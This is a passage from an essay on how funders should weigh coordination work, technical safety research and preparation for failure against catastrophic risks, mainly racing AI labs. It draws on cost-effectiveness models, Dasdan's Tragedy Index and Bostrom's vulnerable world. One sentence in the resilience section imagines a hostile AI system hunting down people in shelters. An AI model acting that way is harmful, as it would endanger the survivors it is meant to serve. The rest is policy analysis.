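Suppose only one lab will use the method unless something changes, and the funder can afford one of two projects. Negotiators could raise the chance that all three labs adopt the method by 5 percentage points, which would reduce risk by 0.05 × (10 − 1.7), or about 0.4 points. Engineers could raise the chance that the method becomes costless by 10 percentage points. Every lab would then use it, so their project would reduce risk by about 0.8 points.

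### What reverses the order

The engineers' advantage depends on several assumptions. The table changes them one at a time.

| Change to the example | Negotiation | Research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 points | 0.83 points |
| Disaster risk is 40% instead of 20% | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Faster racing cancels a third of the gain from a costless method | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| A costless method reaches only labs with half the chance of winning | 0.42 | 0.33 |
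| An agreement is already 60% likely | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Research costs three times as much per point of probability | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The size of the risk doesn't affect how the two projects rank, because both lead to the same outcome. Two people who disagree about whether the risk is 20 or 40 percent can still agree on which project to fund.

Faster racing narrows the gap between a costless method and negotiation but doesn't close it. Racing would have to cancel 42 percent of the gain from the method before negotiation was the better option. Incomplete adoption has a similar effect, and it might happen because a lab keeps the method secret or its rivals distrust it.

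Research is less valuable when an agreement is already likely, because the engineers would often be removing a burden that the labs were about to accept anyway. An agreement is also less valuable when the research is likely to succeed, so a funder can't estimate the combined value of the two projects by adding their separate values. If each project were certain to succeed alone, the second would add nothing.

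With the payoffs above, a lab would adopt the method without any agreement if it lost less than about 15 percent of its speed, because the smaller chance of disaster would make up for the delay. If engineers reduced the slowdown from 60 percent to 30, no lab would change its choice, but if they reduced it to 14 percent, all three would adopt the method.

### Where logarithmic returns come from

The 5 and 10 percentage points are guesses about how far a given sum can move a probability. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of total effort adds the same chance of success. Cotton-Barratt derives this from ignorance. He assumes that a problem takes some fixed amount of work to solve, and that nobody knows even the order of magnitude. As an approximation, he treats every tenfold range between a lower limit x and an upper limit y as equally likely to contain the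 answer. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If the solution could cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely, there is a one in three chance of finding it by $10 million and a two in three chance by $100 million. Each doubling of spending adds 10 percentage points. Failure rules out the lower costs, so after $100 million without success, the chance that the next $100 million will be enough rises to 30 percent.

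Whole fields of research seem to follow a similar pattern. If returns are logarithmic and funding grows by a steady percentage each year, a field should produce a constant number of results a year. Cotton-Barratt points to new drug approvals in the United States, which stayed roughly constant while spending grew exponentially. He notes that young fields may do better. One study of them found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors, so doubling the total increased the number of first-rate contributors by about 41 percent. Work on coordination between AI developers is young enough for this to apply, but counting contributors is a rough way to measure progress.

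Logarithmic returns are also the reason to think that most solvable problems differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100. 80,000 Hours arrived at the same range by judgement when it redefined its measure of solvability. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling the resources spent on a problem might reduce its damage by 10 to 100 percent if the problem is easy, but by only 1 percent if progress is slow. If this range holds, a problem that is a thousand times as important as another and equally neglected is at least ten times as good a use of money, even if it is much less tractable.

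### Agreements that need every signature

Agreements that need everyone's consent can fall outside the hundredfold range. If three labs decide independently, the chance that all three sign is the product of their individual probabilities. Raising one lab's probability by 10 percentage points adds 0.4 points to that chance if the other two are each at 20 percent, and 8.1 points if they are each at 90 percent. With ten countries, the same increase for one country adds about 200 times as much to the chance of agreement when the other nine are each at 90 percent as when they are each at 50 percent.

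The more likely each lab already is to sign, the less the negotiators must raise each lab's probability to make the agreement 5 percentage points more likely. If each lab is 20 percent likely to sign, they must raise every lab's probability by 19 points. At 50 percent they need 6 points from each lab, and at 90 percent only 2.

Real labs don't decide independently. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude from their experiment that competitors' willingness to act safely depends on what their rivals do. The first signature may therefore make the others more likely, and so be worth more than this multiplication implies. But if an agreement takes effect only when everyone has signed, most of its value still comes from the last signatures.

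*Concave and convex altruism* argues that increasing returns like these make some familiar advice unreliable. Neglect is usually a good sign because the first donations can go to the cheapest opportunities. But when an agreement needs every signature, money given to a neglected campaign may be wasted unless many others join. A funder might do better to join a campaign that is already close to succeeding.

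In hindsight, most work on an all-or-nothing agreement turns out to have changed nothing, either because the agreement failed or because it would have succeeded anyway. Its value beforehand lies in the chance that it will be decisive. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* calculates this for a problem that pays off only when somebody fully solves it. If others will spend a total of z₀ before the deadline and a new funder raises that to z₁, the funder's chance of being decisive is

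ln(z₁/z₀) / ln(y/x)

Others might spend $100 million on a campaign for an agreement that would lower the risk of disaster by 8.3 percentage points. If the campaign could need anywhere from $10 million to $10 billion to succeed, adding $10 million has a 1.4 percent chance of being decisive and lowers the expected risk by about 0.11 points. If it would need between $50 million and $200 million, the chance rises to 6.9 percent and the expected reduction to about 0.57 points.

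A single best guess of how much money success requires would be seriously misleading here. A funder who assumed exactly $105 million would be certain of being decisive, while one who assumed $150 million would expect to achieve nothing.

An all-or-nothing outcome is compatible with logarithmic returns if the effort required is uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Cotton-Barratt suggests that political lobbying might fit the model for this reason. The model stops working when people know roughly how much effort is needed. If a treaty needs 50 ratifications and has only 10, the next doubling of effort may change nothing, but once it has 49, doubling the effort put into the last country matters far more than any earlier doubling did.

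### Common errors

The difficulty of coordination isn't enough reason to dismiss a risk, as people sometimes do, because "hard" could mean a 1 percent chance of success or one in a billion, and the two call for different decisions. In the three-lab example, raising the chance of joint adoption by one percentage point lowers the risk by about 0.08 percentage points. If the disaster would kill 8 billion people, that saves about 6.7 million lives in expectation.

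*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* recommends "moderate fatalism" about such problems, which means accepting that your work probably won't be decisive while thinking that the small chance it will be still justifies doing it. This is reasonable only if there is some evidence for that chance, since an invented one could justify almost anything. The evidence might be that similar agreements have been reached before, or that only a few people would have to change their minds.

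Multiplying averages is a less obvious mistake. The same essay describes a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000, but the chance of solving it in an hour is less than 0.1 percent. The other pays $1 and is easy. An hour's work on the box is worth about $1 on average. Multiplying the average prize (about $500) by the average chance of success (about a half) gives $250, which is far too high because the large prize comes with the almost impossible puzzle.

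More dangerous races may also be harder to slow. Suppose three labs are equally likely to be in a close race, with a 35 percent risk of disaster, or a relaxed one, with a 5 percent risk, and that an agreement would halve the risk in either case. If negotiators can raise the chance of an agreement by 1 percentage point in a close race and 9 points in a relaxed one, their work reduces the expected risk by 0.2 percentage points. Multiplying the average risk reduction from an agreement (10 points) by the average increase in its chance (5 points) gives 0.5, which is 2.5 times too high. But if greater danger makes the labs more willing to cooperate, so that negotiators can raise the chance by 9 points in a close race and 1 point in a relaxed one, the reduction is 0.8 points. The estimate therefore differs fourfold depending on whether danger makes agreement easier or harder, even though the averages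 are the same.

80,000 Hours warns that informal use of its framework can lead to double counting. An analyst might cut the tractability of the safety method sixfold because only one lab will use it, then cut neglectedness sixfold too, reasoning that other funders stay away for the same reason and so the problem's neglect is no advantage. The estimate would then be 36 times lower instead of six. Neglectedness should measure only how much others are spending, and their reasons for staying away should count under tractability. The opposite error is to rate a problem as tractable because a small sum would achieve a lot, then raise its score again because its budget is small.

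Funders can also overestimate tractability by treating technical success as risk reduction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence of how well these work over the long term. Counting adopted measures is better than counting inventions, but it can still overstate how much risk has fallen, because some measures may not work and companies may drop others when they become expensive.

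Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that even successful AI safety research is not enough by itself, because AI that does what its makers want still gives an advantage to whoever builds it first. That is a good reason to expect the race to continue, but it doesn't show that the research fails to reduce risk. In the three-lab example, a costless method halves the chance of disaster without slowing the race, as long as the labs don't respond by racing faster.

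### The Tragedy Index

Dasdan also proposes a "Tragedy Index" that scores how severe different coordination failures are. AI governance scores highest of the ten cases, ahead of climate change and nuclear rivalry. An earlier version of the paper concluded that coordination on the most advanced AI was orders of magnitude harder than on either. The November 2026 version, which corrects the index's arithmetic and interpretation, reduces the difference to a factor of about four.

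The index grades each case on five conditions: the number and variety of actors, the harm each does to the others, the incentive to defect when others defect, the size of the collective loss, and the difficulty of enforcement. A Low grade counts as 10, Medium as 100, High as 1,000 and Extreme as 10,000. The score is the fifth root of the product of the five numbers, which is the same as

10^(average grade)

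with Low counting as 1 and Extreme as 4.

| | Actors | Harm to others | Incentive to defect | Collective loss | Enforcement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | High | High | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme | 3,981 |
| Climate change | High | High | Medium | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
| Nuclear rivalry | Low | Extreme | High | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
| Bank runs | Extreme | High | High | Medium | High | 1,000 |
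| Hockey helmets | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | 16 |

The grades for AI add up to 18 and those for climate change to 15. AI scores four times as high as climate change because each grade counts as ten times the one below. If each grade counted as twice the one below, AI would score 1.5 times as high, and if it counted as a hundred times, 16 times as high. Dasdan acknowledges that the choice of ten is somewhat arbitrary, that the grades are personal assessments, and that the scores don't measure probabilities. A computer has checked the arithmetic but can't check the grades themselves, such as whether the incentive to defect over AI is Extreme or High.

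Small disagreements about the grades can change the results considerably. Someone who thinks inspectors could count chips and data centres might grade enforcement High instead of Extreme, which would lower AI's score to 2,512. Dasdan gives a score of 1,585 if companies could recover from falling behind and the losses were not permanent. If three of AI's grades each dropped one level, AI would tie with climate change.

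Bank runs already get the same score as climate change, so the score is a poor guide to whether a problem can be solved. Dasdan grades each case as it would be without its remedy. Bank runs have a good remedy in deposit insurance, which removes the reason to rush to the bank, at least for deposits below the insured limit. Before anyone thought of deposit insurance, a funder who judged tractability by the score would have ranked bank runs among the hardest problems on the list.

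The index also goes up when the collective loss is greater, although a greater loss can make cooperation easier to sustain. Dasdan's own analysis of repeated games shows why. If a cheat gains G in one round, and each player loses v in every round after cooperation collapses, the threat of collapse is enough to sustain cooperation as long as

G / v ≤ ψδ / (1 − δ)

where ψ is the chance that others detect the cheating and δ is how much the next round counts compared with this one. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, G and v are both 1. If δ is 0.9, others need at least an 11 percent chance of detecting a cheat. If mutual inaction were worse by another unit, v would be 2, and a 6 percent chance would be enough. The index would stay the same or rise, even though the players would need less monitoring.

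Dividing a problem's priority by its index score would penalize it for having higher stakes. Raising the collective loss by one grade multiplies the score by 1.58, so the problem would look 37 percent less tractable only because it was more important. The index also doesn't distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a coordination game, because it grades the incentive to defect when others defect, which exists in both. If AI governance is a coordination game, as Dasdan accepts it may be, credible assurance could achieve much of what the index suggests would require a strong enforcer.

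The separate grades are more useful than the total. They suggest that people working on AI risk should look for ways to check whether promises are kept and to reduce what a developer loses by coming second, whereas a climate funder might focus more on the large number of countries and companies involved. To estimate what either kind of work would achieve, a funder would still need to know how much it changes the chance that others act.

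## Choosing between technical work, coordination and preparation for failure

Some work reduces a catastrophic risk even if nobody else changes what they do, while other work achieves nothing until several governments sign a treaty. A funder who expects little cooperation should prefer work that doesn't need it, provided such work exists and can reduce the risk enough to matter.

### From work that needs nobody to work that needs everybody

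Deflecting an asteroid, which NASA tested in 2022 at a cost of about $325 million, needs almost no cooperation. Technical work like this fails when the technology isn't good enough. According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, no known method would deflect an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction.

Making safety cheaper can also work without an agreement. Far-UVC lamps, for example, emit ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs and appears to be safe for people in the room. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* grants list includes $754,525 for a study at the University of Pretoria. An employer might install the lamps just to reduce sick leave, and everyone the staff meet would benefit too. In AI, the research nonprofit FAR.AI is using part of its new funding to expand its technical team from 15 researchers to more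 than 30, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Either project could fail because the result still costs too much to adopt. Developers may also respond to safer AI methods by racing faster.

Other projects try to change the contest itself by reducing the number of rivals, the enmity between them or the size of the prize. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, funds unofficial talks between current, former and likely future officials of rival powers. It estimates that philanthropists spend a total of $1 million to $4 million a year on such talks involving the United States. It also says its grants restarted conversations between the United States, China and Russia on nuclear stability, but that doesn't show that the grants reduced enmity. Participants can't commit their governments, and a new leader can quickly undo years of goodwill.

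One organisation can build a monitoring system but can't make it useful by itself. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave $3.43 million to the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater. An early warning saves lives only if somebody acts on it, and reporting a threat can harm the country that does so. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa, which gave other governments a reason to withhold similar warnings.

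Preparing for failure needs less cooperation. Norway spent about $9 million building the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which stores spare copies of the world's crop seeds inside an Arctic mountain. In 2015 researchers withdrew seeds to replace a collection in Syria that they could no longer reach because of the civil war. The vault might not help after a global catastrophe, because survivors might be unable to reach it or smoke might block too much sunlight for the seeds to grow.

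### Getting the defences built first

Even if a dangerous technology can't be prevented, it matters which technologies arrive before it. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, propose delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Risk-reducing technologies may defend against a danger, make another technology safer or replace it with something less harmful, as solar power replaces coal. This approach requires people to predict what a technology will do and to change the order in which technologies arrive. The researchers think both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can help even when a harmful technology is already widespread. They published a later version as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

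Speeding up a defence takes far less cooperation than delaying a dangerous technology. Suppose five labs are working on such a technology. Each lab's chance of success is the same at every moment, and each would take ten years on average. The first success then comes after two years on average. If one lab quits, the average rises to two and a half years, a delay of six months. But if a funder doubles the effort on a defence that would have taken three years on average, the defence arrives 18 months sooner, and the funder needs no one's permission to do this.

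Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, builds a wider programme on this idea in *d/acc*. He wants to speed up technologies that favour defence and don't give more power to a central authority. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades away because buildings filter their air and about 60 percent of people wear masks or stay home when a test indicates they should. That might be enough. If each case would otherwise cause four more, and filters halved that to two, then 60 percent of people passing on nothing would bring it down to 0.8, and the outbreak would shrink even if the other 40 percent were free riding. Without the filters, the figure would be 1.6 and the disease would keep spreading.

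Buterin says the best objection he heard came from AI safety researchers, who thought very powerful AI might be only a few years away, too soon for the defences to be ready. Another problem is that societies have usually built defences after the damage began. That was tolerable with smog, but it would be too late for a danger that could kill everyone the first time it occurs.

His reply is to rely first on legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly authorisation. Chipmakers and governments would have to cooperate earlier, in a calmer period, to install the mechanism. Any one of the three bodies could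 then stop nearly all AI. If each had an independent 5 percent chance a year of refusing for a bad reason, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be about 14 percent a year.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Some dangers may have no adequate defence. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if people could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a treaty between governments would protect few cities.

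Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means at least 15 percent of the world's population dying, or something about as bad. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

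Persuading potential attackers wouldn't help much. Bostrom guesses that halving their number would reduce the risk from an easily made weapon by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If the answer could lie anywhere across k orders of magnitude, each equally likely, halving the number of attackers prevents devastation in only

log₁₀(2) / k

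of cases. That is 10 percent when k is 3 and 5 percent when k is 6.

He concludes that general protection would require extremely effective policing within countries and a form of global governance that could make states cooperate even on vital security questions. For policing, he describes a world in which everyone wears a camera and microphone that AI monitors in real time. Global governance is more relevant to races and free riding, because a global authority could impose rules that rivals can't agree on themselves, such as forbidding a first strike or compelling every state to cut emissions.

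Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, some of which he describes himself. A world government would be a single point of failure, and if a bad ideology captured it, there might be no other country left to show a better way. Buterin objects that central authorities are often the source of the risk. His examples include the WHO's long failure to acknowledge that COVID-19 was airborne, and the possibility, which scientists still dispute, that government-funded research started the pandemic.

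Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a black ball this century, and a world government would prevent devastation in four cases out of five. That government would reduce the risk of devastation by 8 percentage points. If permanent tyranny is half as bad as devastation, the government is worth having only if the chance of it becoming a permanent tyranny is below 16 percent. Nobody can estimate these numbers confidently, so people who weigh liberty and survival differently will probably keep disagreeing.

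Global governance is also hard to achieve in practice, because states that can't agree to limit one technology would have to agree to obey an authority over many. Bostrom notes that, under his hypothesis, a single superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would also be enough. But the chance to become that superpower is a large part of why states race. States have accepted a more modest form of global governance in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors for one class of weapon.

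### Three chances to stop a catastrophe

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps enough people alive to recover. If c is the chance that prevention fails, g the chance that response then fails, and e the chance that resilience fails after that, the risk of extinction is

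p = c × g × e

If c is 20 percent, g is 50 percent and e is 10 percent, their product p is 1 percent. Halving any of the three halves p. Cutting c by 10 percentage points therefore lowers p to 0.5 percent, while cutting g by 10 points lowers it only to 0.8 percent. A funder should therefore compare the cost of halving each probability. For example, response is close to hopeless after a very large asteroid has struck, so money is better spent on deflection beforehand and on food supplies. As the cheap improvements in one layer run out, spending on another achieves more per dollar, so a large budget should usually cover all three.

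Resilience appeals to people who are pessimistic about coordination because one country can build much of it alone. How much it helps depends on the danger. Isolated shelters might survive a pandemic, but a hostile AI system could search for them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also cite the argument that new shelters would add little, because submarine crews and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection.

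Preparation can undermine prevention. Suppose insurance cut the loss from catastrophe in the chip game from €15 to €5. Even if the threshold were known, a player who didn't pay the €6 share would lose only €5.75, so cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. If everybody stopped buying chips, each would finish with €6 instead of €12.50. This effect matters mainly when the people deciding whether to take a risk are also the people the preparations protect. For example, a bunker with room for the whole government might make a president more willing to go to war, but a seed vault is unlikely to.

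The layers may also fail together. Suppose the world is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and each of three layers fails 10 percent of the time in a friendly world and 50 percent of the time in a hostile one. Each layer fails 30 percent of the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives a 2.7 percent risk that all three fail. The true risk is 6.3 percent, because a hostile world makes all three layers more likely to fail.

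Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term risk factor for conditions like this, which weaken many defences without directly causing extinction. They give an example from aviation, in which terrorists attacked one airport and airlines diverted flights to another. The second airport became so crowded that planes couldn't use their usual routes to the runway, and two collided in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Even a regional war could be a risk factor if it made countries less willing to work together.

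In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord treats war between great powers as a risk factor. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about one in six over the next century. He guessed that roughly a tenth of that risk, or about 1.7 percentage points, would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. That is many times the one in a thousand he gave for nuclear war or climate change alone. These are one person's judgements, but his reasoning shows how peace talks could reduce the risks from pandemics and AI without addressing either directly. In the example above, lowering the chance of a hostile world from 50 to 40 percent would reduce the risk from 6.3 to 5.1 percent.

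### Using AI to reach agreements

Forethought, a research nonprofit, has proposed using AI to make cooperation easier. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommended speeding up tools that help people anticipate problems and coordinate. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, part of a series Forethought began publishing in February 2026, describes six such tools. One would interview up to 300 people privately and redraft a proposal until most of them could accept it. Others would negotiate on a person's behalf, settle disputes or introduce people who have reason to work together.

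The tool most relevant to races is a confidential auditor. Two rivals would agree on a list of questions, and an AI system would read all of one rival's records. It would tell the other rival only the answers and how good its access was, then delete the records. This could ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections that reassure a rival also show it where to attack. Forethought considers the auditor one of the harder tools to build. It would have to detect fake records, and both sides would need proof that the computer was running the program they had agreed on. They might also have to buy the auditor from one of the companies it would inspect.

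Even good AI negotiators can't remove the incentive to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, they might find the best deal in a second, but each side would still gain by breaking it. Forethought points out that parties will sometimes benefit from misleading even a neutral mediator. So the tools are likely to help most where bargaining is slow or information is missing, and least where one side would rather win than cooperate.

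Coordination tools could also help the wrong people cooperate. Forethought gives price-fixing, crime rings and coups as examples. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, a 2026 call for proposals that typically offers $30,000 to $100,000 per project, also warns about collusion. Participants in a retreat described in Cooperative AI Foundation's *What would success look like* suggested starting with low-stakes uses in local governments. Forethought expects companies to pay for negotiation and arbitration tools because they would save money. Confidential monitoring will probably need money from governments or donors, because it costs a lot at the start and benefits nearly everyone a little.

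### When to start

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives reasons both to wait and to start early. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help, so early research may address the wrong problem or do what others would have done anyway. Ord thought specific research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done late. Recruiting people or changing a field's direction could be worth ten times as much if done early, because the benefits have longer to build up. Work that must be done in many successive stages also needs to start early.

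His main example shows how waiting can go wrong, because people can misjudge the date of a danger as easily as its nature. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He suggested concentrating on recruitment and direction for a decade, with more specific research after that, though he allowed for some early research to find out which risks were real and to make the field respectable. Anyone who followed this advice closely would have turned to specific research in about 2024. By September 2026, Amodei was asking for an extra year or two to study the dangers of models that already existed.

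Bostrom notes that governments need time to hear the case for an agreement, negotiate it, and set up institutions, and that holdouts can delay it for decades. Once a danger becomes obvious, protection could be needed much sooner than that.

Suppose that each year has a 10 percent chance of a crisis that makes governments willing to sign an agreement, that their willingness lasts only that year, and that inspection equipment takes five years to build. If engineers start now, there is a 65 percent chance that a crisis will occur within the next 15 years, after the equipment is ready. If they wait for the first crisis before starting, they need a second one after they finish, and the chance of that within the same 15 years is 26 percent. Starting now is better unless the early equipment has more than about a 60 percent chance of being obsolete when the crisis comes.

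The ozone negotiators had a head start because governments had signed a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. The convention didn't limit CFCs, but it gave countries a forum for negotiating limits, and the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. Technical groundwork can also succeed while politics holds up the treaty it supports. In 1976, twenty years before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an international group of scientists began working out how to detect secret nuclear tests. The resulting network has detected North Korea's tests, but the treaty has never taken effect because the United States, China and several other countries haven't ratified it.

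Detailed rules go out of date faster than skills and relationships. A 2024 bill in California would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon reported training a leading model for about $6 million. An inspector who knows how to check a data centre without exposing its secrets would still be useful after such a fall in costs, and so would a Chinese official who trusts an American one. This suggests funding inspector training and contacts between officials early, and setting exact thresholds later.

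### Whether pessimism fulfils itself

People who work on coordination sometimes worry that calling it hopeless makes it so. They are right about the first section's coordination game, where each country needs 75 percent confidence in the other to cooperate. A forecast of failure that lowered this confidence from 80 to 70 percent would cause the failure. The forecast would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma.

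Experiments give the idea some support. In one, run by some of the researchers from the 125-country climate survey, correcting American adults' underestimates of how much others were willing to do about global warming made them more willing to give money to the cause. But generous pledges didn't help the chip-game players who faced an unknown threshold, because the pledges didn't change their incentives.

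Pessimism about coordination may do more damage by changing what gets funded than by lowering morale. If funders decide that the United States and China will never agree, nobody builds the inspection equipment, and an agreement becomes harder even if both governments later want one. An official who is sure that a rival will race also makes agreement harder, because the rival can see the official's preparations. Grace doubts that coordination on AI is really so hard, and if enough of the people involved shared that doubt, coordination would become a little easier. But optimism can also do harm. A country that wrongly trusts its partner loses 3 units in the coordination game, and a funder who is sure of a treaty may not prepare for failure.

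### Where the money goes

Most traceable private funding for catastrophic risk goes to AI, and much of that goes to technical work. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A tally on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, lists $324.3 million of grants from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund in 2025 and $240.6 million so far in 2026, but it omits at least one grant of $160 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million in 2025, 86 percent of it for AI and 7 percent for biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. A nuclear risk consortium of four funders received nearly 500 applications in its first round and funded 12, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025*.

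| Work | Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research, security and building up the field | Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million |
| AI, all kinds | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | about $29 million |
| Biosecurity | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | about $2.4 million |
| Nuclear risk | Consortium's first round | $5.44 million |
| Unofficial diplomacy involving the United States | All philanthropists, per year | $1–4 million |

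AI safety work has also shifted toward technical research. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field, finds that work on foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent of notable events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 percent.

One funder's commitments to AI safety research, security and field-building were therefore about 90 to 350 times as large as all philanthropic spending on unofficial diplomacy involving the United States. If returns are logarithmic and the two kinds of work matter equally, an extra dollar does more good in diplomacy unless the safety work is at least 90 times as tractable. Tractability is thought to vary by a factor of 100 across most solvable problems, so a 90-fold difference would span nearly the whole range.

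The comparison favors diplomacy in some ways. It leaves out the billions that governments spend on their own diplomats, which should count towards how well funded this work is to the extent that they do the same job. Official diplomats, however, often can't explore an idea without seeming to endorse it. Founders Pledge also raises money for these talks, so it has a reason to stress how little they receive. But the table also leaves out the good deal of safety research that AI companies fund.

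A field this small may also be unable to use much more money well. Both sides trust only a limited number of retired generals and former ministers, so much of a sudden $50 million might go to conferences of little value. But an extra $2 million would increase the field's budget by at least half, and it would be less than 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety research, security and field-building in 2025.
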